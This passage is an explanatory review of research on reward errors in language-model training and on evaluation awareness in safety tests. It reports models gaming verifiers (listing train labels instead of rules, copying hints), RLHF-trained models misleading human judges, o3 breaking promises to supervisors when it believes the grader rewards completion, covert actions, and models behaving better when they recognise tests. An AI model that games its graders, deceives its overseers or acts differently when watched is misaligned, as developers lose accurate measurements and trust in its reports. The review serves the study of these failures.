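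These results rule out a guarantee of detection that holds whatever the truth is, but some attempts at detection can still succeed. For example, someone who knows what a sorting program should do can read a program the verifier accepted and see that it only lists outputs, because they are using knowledge of the task that the verifier's verdicts do not contain.

A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. As Liu and colleagues describe it, training then maximises

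average reward − τ × distance from the reference model,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Moya and colleagues show that if this distance is K, the share of answers that are accepted errors can differ from the reference model's share by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The penalty limits how much worse the model can get, but it limits improvement too, and it contains no information about which accepted answers are wrong.

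### Auditing some of the answers

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct, which is information the verifier lacks. Adjusting the parameters to make the errors found by audits less likely can also make correct answers rarer, because correct answers and accepted errors depend on the same parameters.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove from the adjustment any part that would speed up or slow down the growth of p. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so with p growing at an unchanged rate, whatever the adjustment takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. If audits cover all the accepted errors that the model produces, and the correction stays strong enough throughout training, they prove that

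q at time t ≤ q at the start × e^(−mt) + (D/4m)(1 − e^(−mt)).

Here m is the strength of the correction and D is the maximum push towards errors from the verifier's reward. The starting share of errors fades, but a share of at most D/(4m) can persist. If D is 0.4 and m is 2, at most 5% of accepted answers remain errors. Doubling m would halve this limit.

Auditing every answer would be expensive, but a random sample can be audited instead. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of an audit, counting each error found four times makes the estimated adjustment correct on average. The estimate is noisier than one from a full audit, so a particular step may go in the wrong direction. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that could never be audited, just as a validation survey can't correct records from clinics it never samples.

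### The experiment with a language model

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task where they knew every right answer. The model had to replace each of six digits with two others according to a rule, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a mistake in the other ten, so if the model copied the hint, the verifier accepted a wrong answer. The table shows average results on test prompts from five training runs of each kind.

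| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, training produced a recorded gain of about 30 points, because mean error rose by 58 points while correctness fell by 28. The verifier's false-positive rate rose from 56% to 99%, although the verifier itself did not change. It accepted about 99% of answers from each of the three trained models, so its verdicts barely distinguished the best model in the table from the worst.

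Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took only about 72 audits per run. Most of the benefit evidently came from having audits, and the more elaborate correction was not essential. Simply training against the errors that audits found gave 98.4% correct answers with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited, slightly more than in the table. The more elaborate correction did reach high correctness sooner.

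The experiment shows that the effect can occur outside the idealised theory, but it was set up to make errors easy. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers had trained the model on examples that included copied hints, so it did not have to discover copying on its own. The audits were also always right, whereas human reviewers of long programs or proofs would sometimes make mistakes.

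The theory also assumes that training follows the exact average effect of the reward in infinitely small steps, while real training uses samples and larger steps. Another assumption is that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If it did, training could make accepted errors rarer and still reduce correctness, by removing wrongly rejected correct answers faster than it added accepted correct ones. Both p and q are averages over all prompts, so a model may improve overall while getting worse at some kinds of question.

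### Reward errors that are harmless or useful

It would be a mistake to conclude that a more accurate reward always trains a better model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the family of training methods that most language-model developers use. In their simplest case, an answer's tendency to become more likely is

its current probability × (its reward − the average reward).

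An error in the reward usually does little damage if the answer's reward is still below average, because training will not make that answer more likely. Errors also matter little for answers that the model hardly ever gives when training starts. But the starting probability below which an error is harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a wrongly rewarded answer that is too rare to matter in a short run may matter in a long one.

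Some errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula, the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, and the push towards the best one is 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016. The model therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer. Once it gives that answer nearly every time, little pushes it towards any other.

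If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer gains. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof covers a single prompt and unrelated answers. If learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, as learning simple algebra might help with harder algebra, the mediocre answer may not be an obstacle.

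They tested a practical version by training the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

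Which of these rewards is wrong depends on the target. If only a fully correct response has any value, giving half points is a harmful error. If a half-correct response is worth half as much as a fully correct one, the all-or-nothing reward is wrong, but its error can be useful.

Shang and colleagues also used 13 reward models to train four language models, and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced. A measure of accuracy that ignored errors that were probably harmless usually predicted improvement better than the standard measure did. But the correlation was below 0.4, and was negative in some settings.

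These findings are compatible with the results on accepted errors. In the digit experiment, copied hints were common from the start and earned the full reward, a case that Shang and colleagues also expect to be harmful. The errors they consider useful give an answer too little reward, whereas the verifier of Moya and colleagues errs only by giving too much. Even an error that helps training makes the reward a misleading measure of the result, so a developer who underrates mediocre answers to speed up learning needs a different score to find out how good the trained model is.

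### Where the comparison with programme evaluation fails

In most evaluations, analysts can correct the record afterwards without altering what happened. The ASPIRE trial's estimate changed once researchers had parents' reports, but this didn't affect the care that the clinics had given. In reinforcement learning, the recorded outcome is also part of the treatment, because the model is trained on it. Correcting the verdicts after training gives a better estimate of the model's performance, but it doesn't produce the model that training with a better verifier would have produced. A school bonus based on exam results is partly similar because it can influence teaching, though it doesn't adjust anyone's teaching after every answer.

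Training also searches for whatever earns reward, including answers the verifier wrongly rewards. It can try a vast number of answers and reinforce the rewarded ones, even if nobody intends to exploit the verifier or knows it has a flaw. A teacher who finds a way to inflate scores may hold back out of conscience or fear of getting caught. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which applies to real improvements as much as to exploits. Error rates observed among teachers or clinics are therefore a poor guide to how far error might rise under training.

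Training usually has no lasting control arm. It produces a series of models, each slightly different from the last and each answering different prompts. A saved copy of the original model can serve as a control, with one advantage over a control school: it can answer the same prompts as the trained model on the same day. But comparing the two models measures only the overall effect of training. A developer would need another training run with a more accurate reward to find out how much harm the verifier's errors did.

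Using the number of answers as the sample size can also overstate precision, because all the answers from one trained model depend on a single training run. Another run with different random choices might produce a different trick or none. In the digit experiment, with a quarter of answers audited, the standard deviation in correctness between runs was about 2 points. Collecting more answers from a single run could not have revealed this variation.

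## Experiments on trained language models

In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues knew every right answer and had put the tempting mistake into the prompts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in more ordinary tasks, with people as judges, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their study has what an evaluator needs to measure differential error: an answer key, human verdicts on the same answers, and a model before and after training.

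### Wrong answers that people approve

One task was reading comprehension. The model was given a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers, and it chose one and argued for it. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. The other task was to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

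For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of such answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule approximated human review, since people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple cases.

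Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. Like blinded assessors in a medical trial, the judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

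| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, so most of the extra approval was error. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply paying less attention. They found the model's evidence more convincing, even when the model had invented it, and found its programs harder to read.

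The models never trained on these judges' verdicts, so the verdicts are a kind of audit measure. The verdicts were still distorted, because the judges shared weaknesses with the reward.

### Why the comparison uses the same questions

The false-positive rates in the table cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if no wrong answer had become more convincing. Suppose judges accept 30% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. Before training, the model gets 50 easy and 50 hard questions wrong, and judges accept 45% of those answers. Training then teaches it to answer 40 of the easy questions correctly. Of the 60 wrong answers that remain, judges accept 55%. The rate rises by 10 points only because a larger share of the remaining wrong answers are to hard questions. On the 60 questions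 that both versions got wrong, the rate is 55% both before and after training.

The restriction isolates the error especially well in the reading task. Each question had only two options, so two wrong answers to it must have chosen the same option and can differ only in their arguments. Programs, however, can be wrong to different degrees. By this definition, a program that fails one of 34 tests is as wrong as one that fails them all, so some of the extra approval could have gone to programs that were closer to working. Wen and colleagues give examples in which the trained model's program passed more of the full tests than the original model's, and others in which it passed fewer.

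About 100 questions in each setting met the condition. If each answer had one independent verdict, each increase would be uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. All three increases are larger than that.

Wen and colleagues also trained the model on correctness itself. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So flaws in the rewards, and not just further training, seem to raise the false-positive rate.

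### Stories cut too short

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but came to dispute it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. When they ran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each passage to under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. When they asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, it answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

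The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but no part of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. Since the model being trained could not find the right answer either, training could only make its arguments sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper does not mention these features. A table in an appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for an abbreviation.

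They then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, asked for reasoning before the answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

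To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues put the short passages back and kept everything else the same. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which conflicts with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original setup. Some of the difference must come from the new language model or the new instructions, which they did not test separately.

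They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether judges would accept a larger share of the repaired model's wrong answers. Higher accuracy does not settle this. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the false-positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, wrongly approved answers would fall from about 24 in every 100 to about 20, because far fewer answers would be wrong. The training would clearly be worthwhile, even though the judges' error would still be differential.

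### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the reward to be flawed so they could test whether training against weak supervision produces answers that mislead people. They said they had not instructed the model to mislead anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They did not show the reward model the long article because, they argued, real reviewers with little time cannot check one either. They added that common training software cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may also cut them. They accept that people can disagree about which deception counts as intended.

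The comparison with hurried reviewers is only partly convincing. Chandna and colleagues point out that in the earlier research that the design drew on, judges who could not read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study also had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

The dispute does not change the finding that human judges approved more wrong answers from these trained models, and the comparison on shared questions is a sound way to show it. The results are good evidence that training on an uninformative reward can make people err more often. However, they do not reliably show how much this happens when the model and the reward both have the information they need, and the figures from the reading task probably exaggerate the effect.

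The programming result is less affected. Its reward came from running real tests, and the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. A limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

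### Lists in place of rules

With an automatic verifier, researchers can recheck the same answers under a stricter test without human judgement. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", but the verifier checks only whether the answer gives every listed train the right label. Some models passed the check by listing the labels one by one, without giving a rule.

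Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains and their cars and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. Both verdicts are on the same answer, so differences in difficulty or effort cannot explain a disagreement between them. The table gives results for 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group.

| Model | Hardest puzzles truly solved | Lists accepted as rules, all puzzles |
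|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, the original verifier accepted 184 lists from GPT-5 nano. It would have recorded a success rate of about 77% for that model and 50% for GPT-5, reversing their true order. The error also responds to reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers. Raising GPT-5 mini's effort from low to high increased its true success rate on the hardest puzzles by 36 percentage points, but the verifier would have recorded an increase of about 60.

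Lists appeared only in models that were trained with verifiable rewards, or that Helff and colleagues presumed were, since OpenAI does not publish the details. This suggests that such training leads to lists, but those models differ from the others in many ways, and some of them produced no lists. The two OLMo models are more comparable, because version 3.1 had a longer period of the same kind of training. It produced 13 lists, while the other produced none.

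The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy was trained with the original verifier and the other with the stricter verifier, which renames the trains. In the run with the original verifier, the two verifiers' scores rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept rising while the stricter verifier's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

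A developer who validated the original verifier at step 200 would have found almost no error, but that result would have been useless for judging the verifier at step 500. A pilot of a school bonus has the same problem if the bonus rate is too low. The experiment covers only one type of puzzle and one fairly small model. Renaming also catches only answers that depend on names, so the verifier could still accept other wrong answers when the gap is near zero.

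### A leaky verifier whose error did not grow

An imperfect verifier does not always make error grow. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained some copies of small models to write programs using a public set of problems with about three tests each, and other copies using the same problems with about 105 different, automatically generated tests. Zhang chose the main comparison in advance and repeated each version of the training five times.

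Models trained with few tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained with the larger set. When both groups were scored with the larger set on new problems, the models trained with it were ahead by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The extra reward therefore came almost entirely from the difference between verifiers, and training with fewer tests harmed learning little or not at all. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set also stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last.

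About half of those programs were actually wrong. The others failed the stricter verifier for other reasons, such as mistakes in its extra tests. Counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the estimated number of accepted errors.

The two studies' results probably differ because the models could learn a trick that works every time in the train puzzles but not in Zhang's problems. In Zhang's problems, a weak set of tests let through particular mistakes on particular problems, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no general trick for training to reinforce. Correct and wrong programs that passed the tests also earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones.

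Zhang could predict which problems the errors would occur on. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the original model and ran both sets of tests on them to give each problem a leakiness score. The rank correlation between this score and the share of accepted errors during training was 0.80. The score shows where a verifier is weak, but not whether a model will learn to exploit the weakness during training. The result applies only to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

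### Training that rewards exploiting the grader

A deliberate attempt to defeat the check is different from a wrong program that happens to pass. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model during training for openly exploiting the grader can make it misbehave in other situations too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write that this likely happens because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

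If that is right, correcting the score on the original task does not reveal the full harm. An audit might find that 10% of accepted programs are wrong without measuring whether the same training has made the model less honest elsewhere. Zhang suspects that ordinary mistakes are less likely to spread this way because they do not resemble cheating, but has not tested this.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tried to measure the change in motive directly. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns reward behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then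 gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These were versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The 87% shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. An evaluator who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late version was more honest than the early one.

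The difference between the copies is more informative than either percentage, because both sets of documents mentioned honesty often and both made the early version break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognise such a conflict as a test and choose the side they expect evaluators to prefer, which would make the measured difference too small.

### A safety test that the model may recognise

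Evaluation awareness can affect a developer's measurement of whether a safety method works. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports a study, conducted with OpenAI, of a method for reducing covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consult written principles against deception before acting, then tested them in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

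| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The true outcome here is how often the model would act covertly in real use, and the recorded outcome is how often it does so in the tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the recorded rate is too low. If the safety training also makes recognition more common, the recorded rate falls further below the true rate, and the training looks more effective than it is.

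Both conditions seem to hold to some extent. o3 took covert actions more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted such thoughts. Mentions of testing also increased after safety training. They rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during a separate run of ordinary capabilities training too, so safety training is not the only cause.

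A simple calculation gives the share of tests that o3 would have to recognise to explain the fall in its covert actions. Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, never suspects a test in real use, and is equally likely to recognise any test. Its rate of covert action in real use is then the recorded rate divided by the share of tests it does not recognise. If it recognised 2.3% of tests before training, its rate in real use before training was 13.3%.

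| Tests recognised after training | Covert actions in real use after training | Real fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.4% | 12.9 points |
| 50% | 0.8% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 4.0% | 9.3 points |
| 97% | 13.3% | 0 |

If every test were equally recognisable, the trained model would have to recognise almost all of them for recognition to account for the whole fall. But this assumption favours the conclusion that the training worked, because tests that tempt a model to deceive may also look the most like tests. If the trained model recognised only tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly, recognising 12.6% of all tests would be enough to produce the entire fall.

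The model mentioned being tested in only 4.5% of samples. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of those samples had it not recognised the test, its rate of covert action would have been 4.9%, and most of the fall from 13.0% would still be real. Test awareness could explain that part of the fall only if the model recognised many tests without mentioning it.

In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the same training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. This was a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions in the tests. OpenAI names awareness of testing as one possible reason for the smaller reduction, but warns that the two figures come from different methods and are not directly comparable. The training may also just have carried over less well, because the conversations mostly invite simpler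 deception, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code. The same ambiguity arises when scores rise more on a state's own test than on a national test with different content.

### Dividing the fall into real change and changed measurement

To separate the real change in behavior from the change in measurement error, researchers would need to run both versions of the model on the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that the model cannot tell from real use. Suppose covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in the test-like setting and from 15.0% to 5.0% in the realistic one. The recorded fall would be 12.6 percentage points, of which 10.0 would be real. The other 2.6 would come from the change in measurement error, from −2.0 to −4.6 points.

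Discarding the samples in which a model mentions being tested can bias the results. If awareness is most common in the most tempting tasks, the remaining samples will tend to come from less tempting tasks, and training may change which samples remain. Experimenters instead have to vary the setting independently of how the model responds to it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* proposes part of this design. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines a "safety validity gap" as

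gap = |safety score in one context − safety score in the other|,

where the two contexts mean the same thing but differ in how much they resemble a test. Harmless prompts serve as a control, since their gap should be close to zero. To divide the effect of safety training, a researcher would have to measure the gap before and after it and keep the sign. A model that goes from behaving 2 points better in tests to behaving 2 points worse has the same absolute gap both times, although its error has changed by 4 points.

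Making a test fully realistic is hard and may not be necessary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses tasks from real deployment to find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested comes from the task or from the artificial surroundings. If a task raises this suspicion as often in real use as in the evaluation, the suspicion affects both and need not bias the result. Only the extra suspicion that the test environment creates causes error.

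### Why counting mentions of a test is not enough

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written mentions as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. In every model, they found a pattern that distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention testing, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers did (the correlation was always below 0.19).

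Their internal measure is also imperfect. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the pattern might partly reflect those differences rather than recognition of testing. Still, artificially increasing the pattern made models mention testing more often, which suggests that it is related to awareness of being tested.

Heidari and colleagues also followed two OLMo models through several stages of training. In the larger one, the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% to 6.1%. Most of the change in the internal pattern came in the first stage after basic training, while mentions rose again in the last stage. Training can therefore change how closely mentions track actual recognition. A rise from 2.3% to 4.5% could mean that o3 recognised more tests, or that it wrote about them more often.

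A fall in how often models mention being tested is as ambiguous as a rise. According to Forkast, a technology news site, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognized tests less often, or it may have written about them less. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. Developers then have a missing outcome instead of a biased one.

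### Awareness does not always improve behaviour

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. During capabilities training, OpenAI's o3 and newer models came to reason more about how a task was graded or supervised, in games and capability tests as well as safety tests. But the effect on behaviour can vary with the model and the task.

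*SayDo* (2026), a study of language models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested awareness of a test and 39% of other episodes. This association may not be causal, because tasks that are easy to recognize as tests may also be ones where the danger is obvious. In at least one episode, the model identified the test and noted that refusing might be the correct response, but still carried out the dangerous instruction. The study did not find that awareness systematically influenced outcomes.

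Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. As its title indicates, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some models misbehave in tests because they are trying to please the researchers, a counterpart of experimenter demand. If this explained part of the 13.0% recorded for o3 before safety training, the training could have removed behaviour that would never have appeared in real use. The recorded fall would again exceed the real one, this time because the test overstated the problem before training rather than understating it afterwards.

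*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that evaluation results alone cannot settle such questions when a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. A model might respond to those cues because it has learned superficial habits or because it pursues different aims in different settings, and it could behave the same way during the evaluation in either case. More tests of the same kind would not remove this limit, which resembles the one that Moya and colleagues proved for a verifier's training record. Researchers need evidence from realistic settings, interventions on what a model believes, or its internal activity. None of these 2026 studies has used such evidence to separate the causes of the fall from 13.0% to 0.4%.
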